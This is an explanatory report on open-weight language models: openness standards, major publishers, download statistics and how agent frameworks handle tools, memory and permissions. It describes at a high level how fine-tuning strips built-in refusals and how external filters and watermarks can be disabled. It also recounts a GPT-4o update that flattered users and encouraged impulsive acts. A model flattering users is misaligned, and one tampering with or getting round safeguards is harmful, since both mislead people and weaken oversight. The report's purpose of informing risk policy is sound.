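# Open-weight language models and open agent frameworks: who builds them, why, and what it means for safety oversight

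## What is an open-weight model?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose weights anyone can download. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and they determine how it behaves. Someone with the weights and a powerful enough computer can run the model without asking its developer, and can also change it and pass it on. A closed model stays on the machines of its developer or a partner company, and users can only send requests to it through that company's service.

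Publishing weights has been popular among language model developers since 2021, according to *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025), which draws on interviews with the developers of 14 open-weight language model projects. Hugging Face, the main site for hosting and downloading models, now holds more than two million models of all kinds, according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*. Some companies better known for closed products also publish weights. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, released two open-weight language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025.

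### Weights, training and fine-tuning

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, by putting the text so far through a long series of multiplications and additions. The model's architecture fixes the order of those operations, and its weights, or parameters, are the numbers used in them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) lists the larger model at 116.8 billion parameters in a 60.8 GiB file, and the smaller at 20.9 billion in a 12.8 GiB file. A model's habit of refusing some requests, like its knowledge of French grammar, is spread across these numbers, so the file has no single line that forbids the model to explain how to make a poison.

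Training sets those numbers in two stages. In pre-training, the developer feeds the model an enormous body of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve its predictions of the next token. This is the more expensive stage. The training run for gpt-oss-120b took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or about nine days for 10,000 chips running at once. Post-training then teaches the model to answer questions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the company usually trains the model on examples of ideal responses first, then has it write its own responses, scores them, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers also train the model to refuse certain requests at this stage.

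Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. It uses the same methods as post-training, so anyone who holds the weights can repeat the process with their own examples and their own standard for a good answer. A university might fine-tune a model for a language that its developer neglected. Other users compress the weights by storing each number less precisely (quantisation), or train a smaller model to imitate the larger one (distillation). The result is called a derivative, meaning a changed copy of the model, and many people upload their derivatives to a hub for others to use.

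A user can run a model at home by downloading the weights, installing a program that loads them into memory, and typing a prompt. Because OpenAI stored most of the weights at 4.25 bits each, gpt-oss-120b fits on a single data-centre processor with 80 GB of memory, and the smaller model runs on a machine with 16 GB. After setup, the computer needs no internet connection, and neither the prompts nor the answers reach OpenAI. The strongest open-weight models are much harder to run. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that serving and fine-tuning the largest ones takes substantial computing power and expertise. People who lack these can rent access from a company that hosts the weights, but they then depend on the host much as the user of a closed model depends on its developer.

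### What a developer can publish

Weights are only one product of developing a model. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024) divides a model into 17 components, grouped into code, data and documentation. The code includes the programs used to prepare the training data and to train, test and run the model. The data include the training text, the test questions and the weights themselves. The documentation includes a full research paper; a model card, which briefly describes a model's uses, test results and risks; and a data card, which does the same for a dataset. The European Open Source AI Index also distinguishes the pre-trained model from the version meant for end users, since a developer can publish the data or weights of one and withhold those of the other.

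A model's licence sets out what the recipient may legally do with it, and terms vary widely among models that are equally easy to download. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index V1.0*, a scoring scheme from a company that compares AI models, finds no meaningful limits in the licence of gpt-oss-120b, while Meta's Llama 2 to 4 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 allow commercial use only with attribution. White and colleagues cite a count that found no licence on about 65 per cent of the models on Hugging Face. They add that the popular open-source licences suit weights badly, because lawyers wrote them for software and weights are closer to data. Nobody has yet tested the difference in court.

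White and colleagues therefore distinguish "completeness", which is how many of the components a developer has released, from "openness", which is whether the licences leave people free to use, study, change and share them. They class BLOOM, which more than 1,000 volunteers built together, as "source-available" because its licence restricts what users may do with it. GPT-J, from the volunteer group EleutherAI, counts as open because it came with the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

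### Two standards for "open"

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the definition of open-source software and the list of approved licences, announced its Open Source AI Definition in October 2024. Under version 1.0, people must be free to use a system for any purpose without permission, study it, modify it and share it. To modify ordinary software properly, a person needs its source code. For a model, the definition requires the weights, the complete code for training and running it, and "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

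To meet the data information requirement, a developer must describe all the training data and say where to get any that is public or available from third parties, including for a fee. The developer need not share every dataset. According to slides on the definition hosted by the OSPO Alliance (2025), the dataset itself should be provided "when allowed", and medical AI was one of the things the drafters wanted to make possible. A hospital could therefore train a model on patient records it must keep private and still satisfy the definition.

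The Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework, the scheme that White and colleagues introduced, sorts releases into three classes:

- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights, a technical report or paper, evaluation results, a model card and a data card.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model, and the evaluation data.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and weights saved at intermediate points in training.

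Each component must carry an open licence. The 2024 paper exempted raw training datasets, which could come under any licence or none. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a presentation of the tool that applies the framework, states the rule without this exception.

The Open Source AI Definition is a test that a release passes or fails. White and colleagues rank releases into classes by completeness, but they insist that openness itself is a yes-or-no condition. Tse and colleagues therefore speak too loosely when they describe both standards as treating openness as a spectrum. In practice, the standards disagree about the minimum a release needs to be called open. Under White and colleagues' framework, a release can be called open at Class III with no training code or training data, but the Open Source Initiative would reject it. Conversely, the hospital's model could pass the definition and never reach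 Class I.

Three releases show how the standards apply in practice. The verdicts on gpt-oss-120b and the class for Olmo 3 are based on comparing what each developer published with the text of each standard.

| Release | What the developer published | Open Source AI Definition | Model Openness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 (Ai2, 2025) | Weights, training data, training code and documentation, on permissive terms | Very probably passes | Class I |
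| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | Weights, code for running the model, a model card with test results | Fails | Class III at most |
| Llama 2 (Meta, 2023) | Weights, under a licence that restricts use | Fails | No class |

Olmo 3, from the research institute Ai2, is the clearest case of a fully open model, with its weights, training data, training code and documentation all public. The OSPO Alliance slides name an earlier OLMo as an example of Open Source AI. Artificial Analysis (2025) gave the family the highest score in its openness index at launch, citing its release of data, code and training details.

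gpt-oss-120b clearly fails the definition but is harder to place in the framework. OpenAI describes the training data in only a few sentences (trillions of tokens of text, with a focus on science, coding and general knowledge). Nobody could rebuild the model from that description, and whether it counts as a data card is debatable. OpenAI also attached a usage policy to the Apache 2.0 licence, and White and colleagues deny any class to a project that imposes acceptable-use conditions, so on a strict reading gpt-oss-120b has no class. DeepSeek-R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a less disputed example of Class III. *Just How Open Is "Open-Source" AI?*, on the blog Why Try AI, reports that the framework's own tool places it there.

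Most models that people call "open source" resemble gpt-oss-120b or Llama 2 more than Olmo 3. White and colleagues found that developers usually release only the architecture and the final weights. The label is often based on the licence alone. Five of the ten open models with the highest usage in a 2026 survey by Mozilla have a licence that the Open Source Initiative approves, but the Initiative warns that an approved licence does not mean that a model meets its definition of open source. Critics call the loose use of the label "openwashing".

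The definition drew objections from the start, as Brockmeier (2024) reported in *OSI board AMA at All Things Open* days after the announcement. OpenUK's *AI Openness Report July 2026* (2026) concludes that the definition did not gain support and that measuring each component separately is probably better. The report also observes that people have begun to say "open weight" instead. That term is accurate for most releases. It means that the weights are available, but not necessarily that outsiders can learn what went into them, which matters a good deal to auditors.

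### Which safeguards leave with the weights

Developers build some safeguards into a model's weights and add external ones around it. For gpt-oss, OpenAI's built-in safeguards included filtering hazardous biological material out of the pre-training data and later training the models to refuse harmful requests. External safeguards include filters that block some prompts and answers, monitoring for patterns of abuse, identity checks, and account bans.

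Only safeguards built into the model are released with the weights. OpenAI's model card says some businesses will need to add their own safeguards to match the protections in OpenAI's services. The company called the document a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build, and be responsible for, the systems around the model.

Users often cannot tell whether an answer reflects a model's weights or the app that runs it. A commentator in Tech Policy Press's *Open Washing Is Everywhere in AI* asked Moonshot AI's Kimi about the history of protest and got an account that omitted China. The commentator conceded that the test used the Kimi app, where filters can differ from those in the underlying model. Someone running the weights on their own computer might get a different answer.

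A developer can publish a filter alongside the weights. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) describes such tools as very valuable but trivial to disable, since the person running the model decides which other programs run with it. That person can just as easily disable the hidden marks that some services add to generated text or images so that others can recognise them.

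A model's built-in safeguards come with its downloaded weights, but they can be removed. Tampering means changing a model's weights or internal workings to remove safeguards or add harmful abilities, and fine-tuning is a common way to do it. Casper and colleagues write that fine-tuning on enough examples can undo any model's safeguards, so a developer can only hope to make the process laborious. Fine-tuning can also weaken safeguards unintentionally. Tse and colleagues cite research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data weakened a model's refusals.

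Closed models have weaknesses too. Cleverly worded prompts can get past the refusals of both open-weight and closed models, and several of the tampering experiments that Casper and colleagues cite used the fine-tuning services that developers of closed models offer to customers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) states that both kinds of model can have safeguards, but that those of open-weight models are much easier to remove. Developers of closed models can also monitor their fine-tuning services and shut out customers who abuse them.

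### Why nobody can recall a release

Casper and colleagues illustrate the loss of control with two OpenAI products. On 24 and 25 April 2025 the company rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. On the night of Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the standing instructions that the model receives before every conversation, which softened the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours and required no action from users.

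OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b. Casper and colleagues put its Hugging Face downloads at more than three million a month. If a serious fault had come to light, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked hubs to take down the old one. Companies that host the model might have followed, and casual users would have found the faulty version harder to get. But every existing copy would have kept working. OpenAI warns in the model card that it can neither add protections nor revoke access after release.

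Casper and colleagues compare the remedies available for GPT-4o and gpt-oss, and do not claim that gpt-oss had a similar fault. According to OpenAI, the GPT-4o update had passed the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway. The problem became clear only in wide use, by which point the developer of an open-weight model can no longer withdraw it. Tests before release therefore matter more for an open model, although they are no better at finding this sort of problem.

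Tse and colleagues call release "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. Some users want this permanence. For example, a hospital or laboratory that has tested one version of a model can keep using it for years, whatever the developer later decides.

### Agents and agent frameworks

An agent is a model that works towards a goal over many steps by using tools such as a browser or a command line. The agent framework is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and permissions and runs its steps. For example, when the model outputs a request for a web page, the framework fetches the page and gives the model the text for the next step. OpenAI trained the gpt-oss models to browse the web, run Python code and call functions that other programmers define, and it published basic software for connecting them to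 such tools.

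## Who publishes open models?

Technology companies in China, the United States and Europe train most of the best-known open-weight models. Research institutes, government programmes and volunteer groups publish others, and far more people convert, compress and fine-tune these models. Most estimates of the publishers' relative importance rely on download records from one hub, Hugging Face, and researchers who count those downloads differently get different rankings.

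### Chinese companies

Most Chinese AI laboratories publish their models' weights, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China. Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud computing company, publishes Qwen, the most downloaded model family. It has released more than 460 Qwen models, according to a company statement reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026). They range from half a billion parameters, small enough for a phone, to hundreds of billions. In July 2026 Alibaba previewed Qwen 3.8, which has 2.4 trillion parameters, as the investor Tunguz noted on his blog.

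DeepSeek publishes fewer models and specialises in very large ones, such as V3 and R1. After R1 became famous in January 2025, several Chinese competitors that had kept their models closed began to publish weights. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face: Spring 2026* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that Baidu went from no releases on the hub in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, while ByteDance and Tencent each increased theirs eight- or ninefold.

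Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. Z.ai publishes the GLM series, and Xiaomi, better known for its phones, released the 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash in December 2025. *The State of Open Models, Summer 2026*, an analysis Hugging Face published in August, found that these three companies publish almost nothing below 70 billion parameters (summarised in The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis*, 2026). Few people can therefore run their models at home. In almost every month of the year to August 2026, the largest new open model from a Chinese laboratory was bigger than any from an American one.

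### American companies

Meta's Llama models were the usual starting point for fine-tuning in 2024. In August of that year they accounted for 44 per cent of new derivatives on Hugging Face, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026). Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, but Meta's share had fallen to 11 per cent by February 2026. Meta and Nvidia each published a new open model in the summer of 2026. Fortune (2026) counts Meta and the start-up Thinking Machines Lab as the most notable recent American challengers, but reports that their releases have generally not matched Kimi K3 in size or popularity with developers.

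Google publishes the Gemma family, whose models are mostly small. OpenAI has released only a handful of open models, yet by spring 2026 they were getting more downloads each month than all of Mistral's models combined. Nvidia, whose main family is Nemotron, and its rival AMD each released more than 200 new open models between January and August 2026, more than any other organisation, partly to show what their chips can do.

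Many of these releases are derivatives of existing models. The AI Wire reports that most American models above 100 billion parameters released in 2026 were derived from Chinese ones. Lambert and Brand assign each model to the country where its publisher is headquartered, so a derivative of a Chinese model can be counted as American.

### Mistral

The French company Mistral led the field before Meta and Alibaba did. In December 2023, 57 per cent of new derivatives were based on its models. By February 2026, the combined share of all European developers had fallen to 4 per cent. Mistral still publishes open models, and released Mistral Small 4 under the Apache 2.0 licence in March 2026.

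Mistral took longer to open its largest model, Large 4. It offered the model through its own service on 6 October 2026, with the weights due on 27 October (Stanciuc, 2026, *Europe's Mistral launches Large 4 to challenge China's lead*). The weights appeared on Hugging Face on 29 October. Mistral used the three weeks in between to train the model further (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*), so the published model differs from the one early customers tried.

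Mistral's Large 4 has about a trillion parameters but uses only 52 billion for each token, because its "mixture of experts" design sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks. This saves computation, but the machine must still hold all the weights, and every example in Mistral's model card uses eight graphics processors. The licence lets people fine-tune the model and use it commercially. News.at's *Mistral Large 4* explains that a company needs a separate licence from Mistral to offer the model to others as a service. That condition alone would keep the model from meeting the Open Source AI Definition.

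### Public, non-profit and volunteer projects

Ai2, the institute behind Olmo, is the most prominent non-profit publisher. Its models had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026. Its datasets and intermediate model versions take up much more space than the final weights. In August 2026, Ai2 (2026) announced that Hugging Face would roughly triple the institute's storage, to nearly two petabytes, and exempt its files from the usual download speed limits.

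Some publicly supported projects focus on languages that large companies serve poorly. AI Singapore, a national research programme, publishes the SEA-LION models for Southeast Asian languages, and the Polish foundation SpeakLeash publishes Bielik for Polish. Other governments work through companies. South Korea named five companies, including LG AI Research and Naver Cloud, as national champions in 2025. In February 2026, three South Korean models were on Hugging Face's list of trending models at the same time.

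Volunteers matter less to the newest language models than they once did. EleutherAI released GPT-J in 2021, and the BigScience collaboration finished BLOOM in 2022. Their work is still used, though. Pythia-160m, a tiny research model EleutherAI trained in 2023, had 13.4 million downloads by May 2026, the eighth most among the language models under one billion parameters that Lambert and Brand track. Some of those downloads probably came from automated software tests, which tend to use very small models.

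### People who convert and adapt models

Most Hugging Face accounts belong to neither companies nor institutes, and many of the busiest of these train no base models. They compress published models and upload them in formats that popular programs can open. One such format is GGUF, which the program llama.cpp uses to run models on ordinary computers. By August 2026, Hugging Face held 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, 54 of them published by Alibaba's Qwen team.

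These intermediaries now account for a large part of the traffic. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, found that among models created in the year to August 2025, an account called lmstudio-community, which repackages models for a desktop app, received 16.4 per cent of downloads, against 9.6 per cent for DeepSeek. Together with two similar accounts, it received over 22 per cent. Unsloth, another publisher of compressed and ready-to-fine-tune versions, is the third-largest source of derivatives on the hub after Alibaba and Google, according to the August analysis as quoted by Constellation Research.

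Longpre and colleagues also found that the share of downloads going to models from unaffiliated individuals rose from 17 per cent before 2023 to 39 per cent in 2025, while the share going to companies fell from about 70 per cent to 37 per cent. Hugging Face repeats these figures in its spring report. The sample covers every kind of model, so the figures don't show that hobbyists now compete with Google in training language models. The individuals' share had already doubled by 2023, after the image generator Stable Diffusion came out and thousands of people began to publish add-ons for it. It reached 40 per cent in 2024 and then stopped growing. Once old models are filtered out, the most downloaded item in the dataset is a set of small detectors used to retouch faces and hands in generated images.

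### Three counts of Chinese and American downloads

Three measurements agree that Chinese models have overtaken American ones, but give very different shares.

| Source | Models counted | Period | Chinese share | US share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Longpre and colleagues | 851,000 models of all kinds | August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1% | 15.8% |
| Hugging Face, spring 2026 | Models on the hub | February 2025 to February 2026 | 41% | 36.5% |
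| Lambert and Brand | About 1,500 language models | March 2025 to March 2026 | 62% | 32% |

Longpre and colleagues had access to Hugging Face's internal logs from June 2020 to August 2025. They counted at most one download per user per day and dropped every model with fewer than 200 total downloads. That left 851,000 of the hub's 1.88 million models, with 2.2 billion downloads between them. The shares in the table cover only models created within the year, because old models attract a lot of automatic traffic from software that nobody has updated.

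Hugging Face's spring report gives the Chinese figure of 41 per cent, and daily.dev's *China is winning the open source AI race* gives the American figure and the dates. The spring report does not explain how it assigned downloads to countries. In Longpre and colleagues' count, 57.6 per cent of downloads went to individuals and international online groups with no clear nationality. Without those downloads, China's share rises to 40 per cent and America's to 37, almost exactly the figures in the spring report. The two sources therefore probably agree on the balance between the countries but differ on whether to include those downloads.

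Lambert and Brand track only text-generating models from leading developers, excluding image generators and the small models that search engines use to compare documents. They count every request for a model's files, so a program that fetches the same model a hundred times adds a hundred downloads. On this measure, total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in late July 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million. The percentages in the table come from the growth in these totals over the final year.

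The date of the crossover is more certain than the size of the lead. Lambert and Brand removed anomalous spikes from the data up to July 2025 but added unfiltered counts from August onwards, so part of the later widening may be automated traffic. Separate data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to models hosted by many companies, also show a shift towards Chinese models. Their share of the open-model text processed there rose from 2.8 per cent to more than 70 per cent in 14 months.

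All three download counts use Hugging Face's records, so they are not independent checks on one another. Four of the nine people who wrote *Economies of Open Intelligence* work for Hugging Face. Lambert also leads the ATOM Project, which argues for more American investment in open models, and evidence that the United States is behind supports its case. None of this makes the numbers wrong, and Lambert and Brand publish their list of tracked models for others to check.

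### Ranking the same developers three ways

The choice of measure changes the results for individual companies even more than for countries. The table below uses Lambert and Brand's data for four developers. Where they give no separate figure for a company, the table shows an upper limit, calculated by subtracting the named companies' figures from the Chinese total.

| Developer | Total downloads by March 2026 | Share of new derivatives, February 2026 | Share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 |
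|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 942.1 million | 69% | At most 14% |
| Meta | 476.0 million | 11% | 0% |
| DeepSeek | 128.2 million (January) | At most 2% | 31.1% |
| Xiaomi | Too few to feature | At most 2% | 27.2% |

Alibaba is first by downloads and derivatives, with Meta second. On OpenRouter, DeepSeek is first, Xiaomi is second, and Meta has disappeared.

Download counts favour developers of small models. Small models need little computing power, so many people download them, and programmers put them into automated tests that download them repeatedly. Models below 10 billion parameters account for about three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand track. In February 2026, six small Qwen models had as many downloads as everything from OpenAI, Nvidia, Mistral, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and MiniMax combined. Many existing programs still load Meta's Llama models from 2024, which raises Meta's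 download count too.

Small models also tend to have more derivatives, because fine-tuning them takes little computing power. So do families that come in many sizes, because a developer can try an idea on a small Qwen model, for example, and then repeat it on a larger one. According to Hugging Face's *Architectural Choices in China's Open-Source AI Ecosystem*, the Qwen model with the most derivatives has only half a billion parameters.

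People use OpenRouter mainly for models they cannot easily run themselves, which helps DeepSeek and Xiaomi. DeepSeek accounts for 47 per cent of tracked downloads among models above 250 billion parameters, the one size class in which Alibaba has no significant lead. Customers can also switch to a new model by changing a line of code, so Xiaomi could go from nothing to more than a quarter of the total within about a month of its model's release. Meta's share fell from 37.4 per cent in January 2025 to zero by August.

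That zero means only that no Llama model made the top ten, because OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data on just the ten most used open models each month. This cutoff also undercounts companies whose usage is spread over many models, such as Alibaba. OpenRouter reported the number of tokens served, not how much anyone paid for them, though people sometimes describe these figures as paid usage.

Researchers disagree about how far to trust OpenRouter. Longpre and colleagues decided against using it because it has a limited range of models and users, and its figures are skewed towards models that are hard to reach through other services. Lambert and Brand reply in effect that all the usage data they examined correlate strongly with downloads. This seems right for countries, but in their own figures companies rank differently by usage than by downloads. OpenRouter is useful evidence of which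 large models programmers rent, but much weaker evidence of which models businesses run on their own machines.

Even two download counts can rank developers differently. In Longpre and colleagues' data, DeepSeek's share of downloads is 9.6 per cent, about twice Qwen's 4.6 per cent. Their method ignores repeated downloads by the same user on the same day, which are probably more common for small Qwen models than for DeepSeek's much larger ones. It also credits a converted copy of a Qwen model to whoever uploaded it rather than to Qwen.

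Lambert and Brand propose a fairer comparison, the Relative Adoption Metric, which sets each model against others of similar size and age:

RAM = D / C

The score is D divided by C, where D is a model's downloads a certain number of days after its release and C is the downloads the tenth most downloaded model in its size class had at the same age. For example, DeepSeek OCR, a small model that reads text in images, had 4.3 million downloads after 30 days. The tenth model in its size class had 500,000, so DeepSeek OCR's score is about 8.6.

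American companies do better on this measure than in the raw totals. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron Super scored 11 after 60. DeepSeek V3.2 stayed below 1 throughout, even though DeepSeek ranked first on OpenRouter at the time. The metric corrects for size, but it misses models that most people use through a hosted service instead of downloading.

Derivative counts also vary with the definition. Hugging Face counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen in August 2026, while Alibaba claims more than 300,000. In its spring report, Hugging Face counted about 113,000 Qwen derivatives but over 200,000 models with any Qwen tag, so Alibaba may be using a similarly broad definition. Hugging Face also puts Google, with 82,506 derivatives, well ahead of Meta, whose total works out to about 58,000. Lambert and Brand give the two companies roughly equal shares of recent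 derivatives, excluding simple format conversions and anything with five or fewer downloads.

### How concentrated is the hub?

Hugging Face's August analysis found that 1.5 per cent of repositories take 99.2 per cent of all downloads. That 1.5 per cent is about 44,000 of the 2.96 million model repositories on the hub at the time, too many to be a tiny elite. The figure mainly reflects how many uploads nobody uses. Of all models, 85.6 per cent have fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and many of these are experiments, coursework or failed fine-tuning attempts.

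The spring report gives a more dramatic figure that is probably a mistake: the 200 most downloaded models, or 0.01 per cent of the total, account for 49.6 per cent of downloads. Longpre and colleagues, whose work the report draws on, give the same percentage for the 2,875 models that were in the top 200 in at least one of 265 weeks.

Publishers are a better unit than repositories for judging who has influence. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face*, a community analysis, finds that 50 accounts receive 80 per cent of all downloads. Longpre and colleagues track concentration over time using the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a standard measure of market concentration. It adds up the squares of the market shares, so a monopolist scores 1 and ten equal competitors score 0.1. Downloads were most concentrated before late 2022, when Google, Meta and OpenAI together had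 40 to 60 per cent of them. Concentration then fell as image generation brought in thousands of new publishers, and in 2025 it began to rise again with the success of DeepSeek and Qwen.

Most downloads go to small, older models rather than the ones in the news. No model from 2026 was among the hub's top 25 by downloads in August, and 13 of the 25 dated from 2022. All-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that converts sentences into numbers so that software can compare their meaning, was downloaded 1.55 billion times in seven months. Models below one billion parameters account for 83 per cent of all-time downloads, and those above 100 billion account for 1 per cent. A regulator who went by downloads alone would spend most of their time on search tools and almost none on the models that raise the hardest safety questions.

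### What downloads miss

Download counts can overstate or understate use. Automated tests inflate them. vLLM, a software package that runs language models on servers, downloads an old 125-million-parameter model from Meta whenever its developers test a change, although hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Coding agents have also begun to download files from the hub on their own, and the August analysis could not identify the software behind nearly a quarter of that traffic in July.

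Download counts can also understate how much a model is used. A bank can download a model once, copy it to its own servers and use it for millions of customers without contacting Hugging Face again. Cloud companies do much the same when they store a copy and rent out access. Large models are the most likely to be undercounted, because few organisations have the hardware to run them and those that do tend to serve many people.

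Hugging Face also has competitors. The most important in China is ModelScope, Alibaba's own site. Download figures from August 2026 are hard to compare because they cover different platforms. Rai's article set Alibaba's claim of more than 3 billion Qwen downloads beside 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta. Alibaba's figure included other platforms, while the Google and Meta figures covered only Hugging Face, according to *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026), from CCPIT, China's official trade promotion body. On Hugging Face, Qwen had about 2.045 billion downloads in 2026, still almost five times Google's total. Rai also gives the 3 billion as the total for six months, while CCPIT gives it as the total since the first release.

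## Who builds open agent frameworks?

Large companies, university researchers and independent programmers all publish agent frameworks. Frameworks cost far less to produce than models, so their builders are more varied than the publishers of large models. Some of the most popular frameworks began as one person's project.

Programmers also call an agent framework a "harness" or "scaffold". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026) compares the source code of eleven frameworks, ten made for programming and one, OpenClaw, as a personal assistant. They range from a research tool with a core of about 100 lines to products with more than half a million lines, but they divide the work in much the same way.

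### How a framework handles one task

Suppose an online shop's program has a bug. When a customer enters two discount codes, it takes the second discount off the original price instead of the reduced one. A programmer opens the repository (the folder that holds the program's files and their history) and asks an agent to fix the bug.

The framework first puts together a prompt with standing instructions, a list of available tools and the programmer's request. Many frameworks add AGENTS.md, a file in which the repository's owners explain how to build and test the program. The framework sends the prompt to the model, runs any tool calls in the reply, and calls the model again with the results. This loop usually ends when a reply contains no tool calls, or when the framework reaches a limit on steps, time or cost.

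To fix the discount bug, the model might search the files for the word "discount", read the file that calculates the total, change a line and run the shop's tests. In *Inside the Scaffold*, Rombaut (2026) examined 13 open-source coding agents and found that every one that lets the model choose its own steps has tools for reading, searching, editing and running code. Some frameworks accept an edit only if the text to replace appears exactly once in the file, while OpenCode tries nine ways of matching it, each more lenient than the last. If the edit fails, the framework sends the error message back to the model, which can try again.

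A model sometimes repeats a failed step. Rombaut cites research in which unsuccessful runs were 12 to 82 per cent longer than successful ones. Google's Gemini CLI stops after five identical tool requests. OpenCode prompts the user for a decision after three, and a framework called Pi has no such check by design.

The framework also manages memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and a long search through the shop's code may exceed that limit. Seven of the eleven frameworks that Barbaste and colleagues studied have a model summarise the older part of a conversation when the conversation nears a set length. Gemini CLI does this at half the model's limit and keeps the latest 30 per cent of the conversation word for word. A summary can lose an instruction, such as a request to leave the tax calculation alone, so Mistral Vibe keeps the user's earlier messages alongside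 the summary. Some frameworks also save notes for future sessions. OpenAI's Codex has a second agent write them without supervision, whereas Gemini CLI puts proposed notes in an inbox for the user to approve.

Permission settings determine which tool requests run immediately, which need the user's approval and which the framework blocks. Gemini CLI has four modes: "plan" allows only reading, "default" asks before each action that could change something, "auto-edit" lets the agent change files but still asks before it runs other commands, and "YOLO" approves everything. Codex can also run commands in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits which files and network connections they can reach. Aider and OpenCode have no sandbox. According to OpenClaw's instructions, tools in the main session run directly on the user's computer unless the user configures a sandbox. None of the eleven frameworks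 adds general rules about refusing harmful requests, because their builders leave that to the model's built-in safeguards.

OpenHands logs every action and result as a separate file, so a programmer can replay the run and see how the agent arrived at its fix. OpenCode takes a snapshot of the repository at each step, which makes a bad edit easy to undo. When someone runs a framework on their own machine, the logs usually stay on that machine.

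Finally, users can install add-ons, most commonly "skills". A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with small programs, for doing a particular job. The shop's team could write a skill for releasing a fix to customers, or download one that a stranger wrote. Nine of the eleven frameworks support skills, and eight of those show the model only a short description of each skill until it needs the rest. Online registries, such as OpenClaw's ClawHub, let anyone find and install other people's skills. Hermes, from the company Nous Research, scans a downloaded skill before installing it and can quarantine it. Its agent also writes new skills after finishing tasks.

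### The Model Context Protocol

The shop may keep its bug reports in one online service and its sales records in another. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way to connect such services to an agent. A programmer writes a small program, called an MCP server, that offers a service's data and functions in a fixed format. Any framework that supports the protocol can then use the server, so nobody has to write a separate connection for every pair of framework and service.

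Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced MCP in November 2024, according to ERP Today's *Anthropic Set to Donate MCP to New Linux Foundation Agentic AI Foundation*. SD Times reported that by December 2025 ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot had adopted it and programmers had created more than 10,000 servers, though that figure doesn't measure how many are used. Eight of the eleven frameworks in Barbaste and colleagues' study support MCP. Pi's developers reject it in their documentation, saying that ordinary command-line programs with good instructions do the same job.

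On 9 December 2025 Anthropic gave the Model Context Protocol to the new Agentic AI Foundation, a fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing the Agentic AI Foundation* (2025) names Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block as the foundation's co-founders. Block contributed its agent framework, goose, and OpenAI contributed the AGENTS.md format. Barbaste and colleagues date the goose donation to April 2026, but the Agentic AI Foundation's announcement (2025) lists goose among the founding projects.

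No single company now owns MCP, but large companies have paid for a say in its future. The Stack reports that eight "platinum" members of MCP's foundation, the Agentic AI Foundation, each paid $350,000 for influence over its strategy, budget and choice of new projects. They are Amazon's cloud business, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. In 2026 the foundation announced 97 more members and a new board chair, David Nalley.

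### Companies, universities and independent programmers

Several companies publish libraries of ready-made parts that programmers can use to build their own agents. The best known is LangChain, from the company of the same name. Microsoft has AutoGen and Semantic Kernel, Google has the Agent Development Kit and Genkit, OpenAI has Swarm, and Hugging Face has smolagents.

Barbaste and colleagues searched the eleven frameworks' code, about four million lines, for these libraries and found that none of the frameworks used one to run its agent. Even Gemini CLI doesn't use Google's own library. The researchers attribute this to programmers finding a loop they wrote themselves easier to debug, which matters when an agent is changing real code. The sample consists almost entirely of coding agents, so it can't show how many businesses use LangChain for other purposes, such as customer service. LangChain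 has also begun to publish its own complete framework, Deep Agents.

The eleven finished frameworks come from every kind of builder:

| Framework | Builder | Source code | Models it can use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Anthropic | Closed | Anthropic's |
| Codex CLI | OpenAI | Open | OpenAI's |
| Gemini CLI | Google | Open | Google's |
| Mistral Vibe | Mistral | Open | Mistral's by preference, and others |
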